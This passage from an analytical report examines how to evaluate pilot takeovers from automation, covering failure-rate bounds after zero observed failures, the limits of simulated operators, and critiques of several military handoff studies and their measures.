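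A programme that reuses earlier results must include the failures. In the rehearsal for the invented trial, two of ten pilots had not responded when the time budget ran out. Adding those ten takeovers to the 288 gives two failures in 298 and an upper bound of 2.1%. If engineers replaced the alert after the rehearsal, the programme has a good reason to exclude the rehearsal results, but the report should still mention the two failures and the change.

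Earlier evidence can also justify fielding the system in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which an autonomous vehicle starts with limited operations and gets more freedom as it operates without failures. For the helicopter, this could mean flying first over empty ranges, where a failed transfer would endanger nobody on the ground.

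### Simulated operators

A computer model of a pilot can perform a million takeovers overnight, which nearly eliminates sampling error. However, the estimated failure rate still depends on how well the model represents the slowest real pilots.

If the simulated latencies have a median of 3.0 seconds and a 95th percentile of 4.5 seconds, and their logarithms are normally distributed, 0.25% exceed the 6-second limit. If the 95th percentile is 4.8 seconds, 0.76% do. A few dozen pilots are too few to reliably distinguish 4.5 from 4.8 seconds, so the share over the limit remains uncertain by a factor of three, however many takeovers are simulated.

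A simulated pilot also notices every request unless the model includes a chance of missing one. Evaluators have to estimate that chance from real pilots' performance, and after 288 successes they know only that it is probably below 1% or 2%.

Simulation is more useful for varying everything except the pilot. Evaluators can replay real pilots' latencies and stick movements with different winds, link delays and distances to the power line. This shows which combinations leave too little room, and the trial can then test real pilots on those. Replaying the movements assumes that pilots would have moved the stick the same way in a stronger wind, which is plausible for the first second or two but not for the whole turn.

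*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning* (2026) estimates how often real crashes happen by using extreme value theory to extrapolate from near misses between simulated cars. Applying this approach to handoffs would require failures that resemble near misses and a realistic model of the pilot's slow responses.

The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing and advises checking that simulated and live results have similar averages and spreads. For rare failures, the evaluators should also compare the tails of the two distributions. They can build the model from half the pilots' data and check whether it predicts the slowest responses of the other half.

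### What a report may claim after zero failures

A defensible statement about the invented trial would read like this:

In a simulator, 24 trained pilots performed 288 scripted takeovers with an 8-second time budget, and none failed. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate in these conditions is 1.0% if the takeovers were independent, 1.6% if takeovers by the same pilot had a correlation of 0.05, and 2.2% if the correlation was 0.10. For each pilot's first takeover, which was unannounced, the bound is 11.7%.

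The statement gives the correlations as assumptions, because the trial could not measure them. It also includes the phrase "in these conditions", because the script set the mix of easy and hard takeovers. It doesn't cover silent failures, which the trial tested in a separate block.

The managers can say that the system meets a requirement of at most 5% failures in this mix of takeovers, since the bound stays below 5% under either correction. They can't say that it meets a 1% requirement, because 1.03% exceeds that limit even before any correction. They also shouldn't call the system "99% reliable" or say that 1% of takeovers fail, because the bound is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate could be a hundred times lower.

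Estimates from near misses, earlier trials or simulated pilots belong in separate sentences, each with its main assumption. For example, the report could say that late responses probably cause failures in 0.04% to 0.31% of takeovers if the tail of the near-miss distribution continues smoothly, and that this range excludes requests the pilot never notices.

If the requirement is that no more than 5% of takeovers fail when pilots are surprised, the trial was too small to show that it was met. Showing this would take 59 pilots, each performing one unannounced takeover without a failure.

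## What published military handoff studies show

The published experiments closest to a military handoff trial are small, and each covers only part of a handoff. Grindley, Parnell and colleagues (2025) drew on several domains to review handover in uncrewed aircraft, reading 188 papers in full and keeping 52 for *Understanding the human factors challenge of handover between levels of automation*. Among military experiments, the US Army study by Vogl and colleagues deserves the closest reading. It used experienced military pilots and objective awareness queries, but its data only partly support its firm design advice.

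### How the Army study worked

The 24 Army aviators had flown about 2,590 hours on average. Each did four tasks at once in a desktop simulation. They kept a drifting circle on a target with a joystick, pressed buttons when warning lights came on, changed radio settings when they heard their call sign, and pumped fuel between tanks. Automation could take over any of these tasks. It scored about 85% on tracking and 80% on the others, about as well as a novice, so giving it every task was not always the best choice.

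A computer model estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the automation was due to take over a task. When it fell below a lower limit, the automation was due to give one back. In voluntary blocks, a switch changed colour when a handoff was due, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In forced blocks, the handoff happened automatically and the pilot could not reverse it.

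Both displays had switches for each task, but only the transparent display had a panel with the workload estimate, the limits and some settings.

Each pilot flew all four combinations for 10 minutes each, in varied orders, with SAGAT freezes in each block. These are the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Level of awareness | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
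|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

### Voluntary handoffs and comprehension

The clearest result is that pilots scored higher on comprehension when handoffs were voluntary, by 0.15 with opaque displays and 0.25 with transparent ones. The average gain was 0.20, with a 95% interval of about 0.13 to 0.27 calculated here from the published test statistic, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

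The wording of the queries is a likelier explanation. Vogl and colleagues print only one comprehension query, which asked which tasks the automation had handled at any point in the previous round. That question is much easier for a pilot who has been turning the automation on and off. A pilot who had turned down every suggestion could answer "none" without looking at anything. In a forced block, the software made the change, and the pilot had to notice it while the other tasks carried on.

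The difference still matters, because a pilot who loses track of which tasks the automation has is confused about control authority. But a pilot can remember the switches without understanding what the fuel levels or radio calls mean, so the result supports only the claim that pilots remember handoffs better when they make them themselves.

A follow-up could record when one pilot switches each task and then impose the same schedule on another pilot in a forced block. Both pilots would have the same history to report, so comparing them could separate memory of one's own actions from awareness. Asking who has the tracking task now would also be more useful than asking about the whole previous round.

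Perception scores were significantly higher with forced handoffs. Vogl and colleagues list this effect but don't discuss its direction. They describe opaque displays with voluntary handoffs as improving awareness "across all facets", although that pairing had the lowest perception score of the four combinations. With forced handoffs, pilots had no suggestions to consider, which may have left them more time to watch the warning lights, the subject of the published perception query.

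These scores can't give a recovery curve, because the freezes were not timed to the handoffs. A pilot might have answered two seconds or two minutes after a handoff. Vogl and colleagues also don't report how many freezes or handoffs each pilot had, and they don't separate handoffs that gave the pilot a task from those that took one away.

### Projection scores that contradict the summary

In the study by Vogl and colleagues, pilots averaged higher projection scores with transparent displays (0.72 and 0.54) than with opaque ones (0.21 and 0.36). However, they write in their summary that opaque displays produced higher projection as well as higher comprehension.

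The follow-up tests don't support the summary. The effect of display type on projection was highly significant (p < .001), but this test shows only that the two displays differed. The p-value of .005 in the summary comes from a combined test of ten awareness measures, which doesn't show the direction of any one of them. A further analysis identified the mix of measures that best distinguished the displays. Blocks with opaque displays scored higher on that mix, and higher projection lowered the score, which again means that projection was better with transparent displays.

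Vogl and colleagues explain the supposed advantage of opaque displays by arguing that they leave pilots with less to attend to. That is plausible, but their averages don't show the advantage. Elsewhere in the same publication, they say that transparency supports projection.

The summary also conflicts with the data on workload. It says that transparent displays increased workload and made pilots worse at multitasking and at monitoring the lights. But Vogl and colleagues had negated the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean higher workload. Without the minus signs, multitasking efficiency was higher with transparent displays (0.76 and 0.83) than with opaque ones (0.62 and 0.64). Monitoring was also slightly better with transparent displays. These were the only two workload measures on which the displays differed significantly, and pilots' own workload ratings were almost identical.

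The method of combining the measures is a likelier cause of these discrepancies than swapped column labels in the table of averages. Correcting swapped labels would make projection and workload match the summary, but comprehension would then be higher with transparent displays, which contradicts the summary. The measures were combined using principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original scores. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a higher combined score can easily represent a worse result unless someone checks it against the raw measures.

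The projection scores also have an oddly wide spread in the opaque, forced condition, where the mean was 0.21 and the standard deviation was 0.41. On a scale from 0 to 1, this is possible only if almost every pilot scored close to 0 or 1. Five pilots with 1 and 19 with 0 would give exactly these figures. Scores in the other three conditions were much less extreme, so pilots in the opaque, forced condition may have received different projection queries, or fewer of them. If so, the queries account for part of the difference in scores between the displays.

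In the published example of a projection query, participants had to say how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. These prompts came every 30 seconds and existed only for the experiment, so the query tested timekeeping that no pilot in service would need. A query about which fuel tank would run low first would have come closer to testing projection.

On this evidence, a programme should not follow the advice to make opaque displays the default. The study also didn't test whether hiding who has control is safe, because even the opaque display kept the switches.

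### What else the Army study measured

The study has no measure of response latency for handoffs. Its closest measure to control-input quality is a tracking score, but the four average scores all lie between 79% and 80%. Each average covers a whole block, so a few seconds of poor tracking after a handoff would hardly change it.

The task scores also combine the pilot's work with the automation's. Radio scores were 62% and 77% when handoffs were voluntary and 48% and 41% when they were forced, and the difference was highly significant. Pilots may have handled the radio better when they had a choice, or they may have left more of it to the automation, which scored 80%.

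Eye tracking showed that while the automation was managing the fuel, pilots spent 18% and 33% of their looking time on that task in forced blocks, compared with 12% and 14% in voluntary ones. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as a sign of distrust, although the trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. The extra looking could also be sensible monitoring, since pilots might get the task back without warning, and it may have made them readier to take it.

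Vogl and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their sample of 24 aviators was small and may have underrepresented mid-career pilots. The experiment had only two levels each of explanation and control, whereas real systems offer many. Trust may take longer to develop than the sessions allowed. The desktop task lacked the motion, stress and stakes of a real mission. The researchers call for tests in better simulators and in aircraft, including the laboratory's research Black Hawk.

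### Six flights in a simulated fighter

Paul and colleagues, a team from France, Canada and the United States, built a testbed called STAR-SKY. Participants flew a simulated Rafale, a French fighter, on a mission to strike ground targets, refuel in the air and avoid missiles. They flew twice in each of three conditions. In the reference condition, they had no help. In the manual condition, they could switch on a simple autopilot for height and heading. In the dynamic condition, an AI system recommended that they hand it control, and they could accept or refuse.

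| Condition | Mission performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) | Alertness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 64% | 33% | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| Manual | 81% | 12.5% | 13.4 | 3.0 |
| Dynamic | 89% | 8.3% | 12.6 | 4.4 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that greater autonomy improved performance and reduced workload. However, these are pilot data for a new testbed, and the paper gives no number of participants, measure of spread or significance test. The missed-strike rates match 8, 3 and 2 misses in 24 attempts. The example mission map has three targets, so four participants flying twice per condition would be enough to produce those rates. If there were 24 attempts per condition, the AI system would have missed one fewer strike than the simple autopilot.

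Practice could also account for the pattern. The sessions are listed in a fixed order of reference flight, manual flight and dynamic flight, repeated once. If participants flew them in that order, the dynamic flights came two sessions later than the reference flights on average. Only details such as map coordinates, call signs and radio frequencies changed between missions, so participants would have had more practice by the time they flew with the AI system.

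Even a larger version of this experiment would provide little information about handoffs, because its scores cover whole missions. Participants rated their own awareness after each flight. Paul and colleagues suggest adding transition warnings and the percentage of takeovers in later studies. It would also be easy to record how long the pilot takes to answer each recommendation and what control inputs the pilot makes after taking the aircraft back.

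### Takeover requests from a ground vehicle

A Swedish experiment did include takeover requests. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, examines how people supervise an uncrewed ground vehicle with a drone flying about 10 seconds ahead of it. Andersson and Othman did the work for EIRA Systems, which is developing such a vehicle for search and rescue. Of the 33 participants, 27 had no military experience.

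Participants watched videos from a ground vehicle and a drone. In one of two missions, the ground vehicle stopped 10 times in front of a possible obstacle and sent a takeover request each time. The participant pressed a key to take over or to let the vehicle continue. In four of the requests that counted, both cameras showed a clear road. In another four, the ground vehicle's camera showed a clear road, but the drone's earlier picture showed a truck or logs blocking it.

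Participants took over in 42 of the 132 conflicting cases (31.8%) and 10 of the 132 others (7.6%). The road was clear every time, so none of these takeovers was necessary. But it is hard to call them errors, because the vehicle had already stopped, nobody was in a hurry, and a participant who saw a blocked road in one picture had good reason to be careful. Military trial designers would need to decide beforehand whether caution like this counts for or against the operator.

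Decisions took 3.57 seconds on average, and conflicting pictures didn't make them significantly longer. That figure isn't comparable with the takeover times from the driving studies, because participants only chose an option and had no instruction to answer as fast as they could.

A production mistake makes the decision times still harder to interpret. The drone's picture of the obstacle should have reappeared at the same time as the takeover request, but in three of the four types of video it came 4 or 7 seconds earlier, so participants could start deciding before timing began. They had this head start in both types where the pictures conflicted, but in only one of the two where they agreed. This could have hidden a real delay, as Andersson and Othman recognise.

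People who drove at least monthly took about 2 seconds longer to decide than those who rarely or never drove. The difference was barely significant (p = .048) and was one of several comparisons, so the result needs replicating. If it holds up, recruiting whoever is available is risky, because the choice of participants could change latency by more than the choice of display.

Participants rated their own awareness, with averages between 5.0 and 5.4 out of 7. The question meant to cover projection asked instead how easy it was to react appropriately. After the experiment, two participants said they had thought the drone was following the ground vehicle. The ratings did not reveal this basic misunderstanding, but a factual question about where the drone was would have.

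The video ended as soon as the participant chose, because the simulator did not yet allow manual driving. The experiment therefore has no control-input scores, and it did not test whether the people who took over could have driven the vehicle past the obstacle.

### Officers and a hidden human

*Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021), a Naval Postgraduate School capstone report, describes an earlier study in which 20 military officers fought a simulated forest fire. The officers could hand off the task of refilling their fire trucks with water by typing requests to what they believed was an automated assistant. The assistant was a person in another room following a script. This method, called a Wizard of Oz study, lets researchers test automation that nobody has built yet.

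Each officer played three 10-minute scenarios, and the assistant became more capable each time. At first it refilled one truck per message, then two, then three. In the last scenario it also offered to refill trucks, and the officer only had to type "y" to accept. The median number of messages stayed about the same, at 14 in the first scenario and 15 in the others. The median number of tasks handed over rose from 14 in the first to 20.5 in the third. Most of that increase came in the second scenario, and the further rise in the third was not significant.

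The officers all used the three versions of the assistant in the same order, on the same map rotated by 90 degrees each time. Brown and colleagues chose a fixed order because going from a more advanced assistant to a simpler one might have confused people, and they acknowledge that this order mixes the effect of the automation with that of learning. The officers' workload ratings didn't fall reliably as the assistant improved.

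The most useful finding for a handoff trial came by accident. A second fire broke out during each scenario, and the assistant reported it in the chat window, without a sound or visual cue. Only four of the first ten officers noticed. The others were busy with the first fire and didn't read the message. They reported falling workload as that fire came under control, because they didn't know about the second. Anyone judging the interface by those ratings would have thought it was working well.

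Brown and colleagues then changed the procedure for the remaining ten officers. If an officer had not seen the message by the five-minute mark, an experimenter pointed out the chat window. This made the workload ratings easier to compare but ended the measurement of missed alerts. The six misses among the ten officers tested before the change give a 95% interval of 26% to 88%. That interval is very wide, but even its lower end is more than enough to reject a silent chat message as a takeover request.

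### Aircrew working with drones

Published work on teams of military aircraft and uncrewed partners can measure something other than a handoff of control. *Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters* is the nearest match. In it, the drones propose targets and leave a person to decide whether each one is valid, but nobody takes over flying a drone.

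*Cognitive reinforcement for aircrew coordination with autonomous collaborative platforms in next-generation fighters* reports a study in which 40 military aircrew flew a virtual-reality mission twice, 24 hours apart. Between the flights, one group practised validating targets in a 45-minute computer session. Training significantly reduced response times and error rates. Perceived workload fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the workload ratings didn't show who had improved most.

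If 45 minutes of practice at a computer can change both speed and accuracy, a handoff trial that compares two stations has to give operators equal practice on each.

### Which measures each study took

The table covers the four studies in which control or a task could be transferred. None of them could have shown that failed transfers are rare, and sample size is only one reason.

The Chalmers experiment had the most countable requests, 330. If 1% of requests led to a failure, and failures were independent, there would be a 96% chance of seeing at least one. But the ground vehicle stopped and waited for an answer, so there was no time budget to exceed. In the Army study, the automation kept a task until the pilot or the software switched it, and nobody defined a failed transfer. Even with a definition, a failure that affected 1% of pilots on their first handoff would have had only a 21% chance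 of appearing among 24 pilots.

| Study | Response latency | Situation awareness | Control-input quality | Errors and failed transfers | Able to detect a rare failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vogl and colleagues | None for handoffs | SAGAT, not timed to handoffs | Tracking score for the whole block | No count of transfer errors | No: 24 pilots and no definition of failure |
| Paul and colleagues | None | Self-rating | None after a handoff | Missed strikes only | No: possibly only four participants |
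| Andersson and Othman | Time to choose an option | Self-rating and gaze | None | Unnecessary takeovers | No: the vehicle waited for an answer |
| Brown and colleagues | None | Whether officers noticed the second fire | None | Missed alerts, in the first ten officers | No: only a very common failure |
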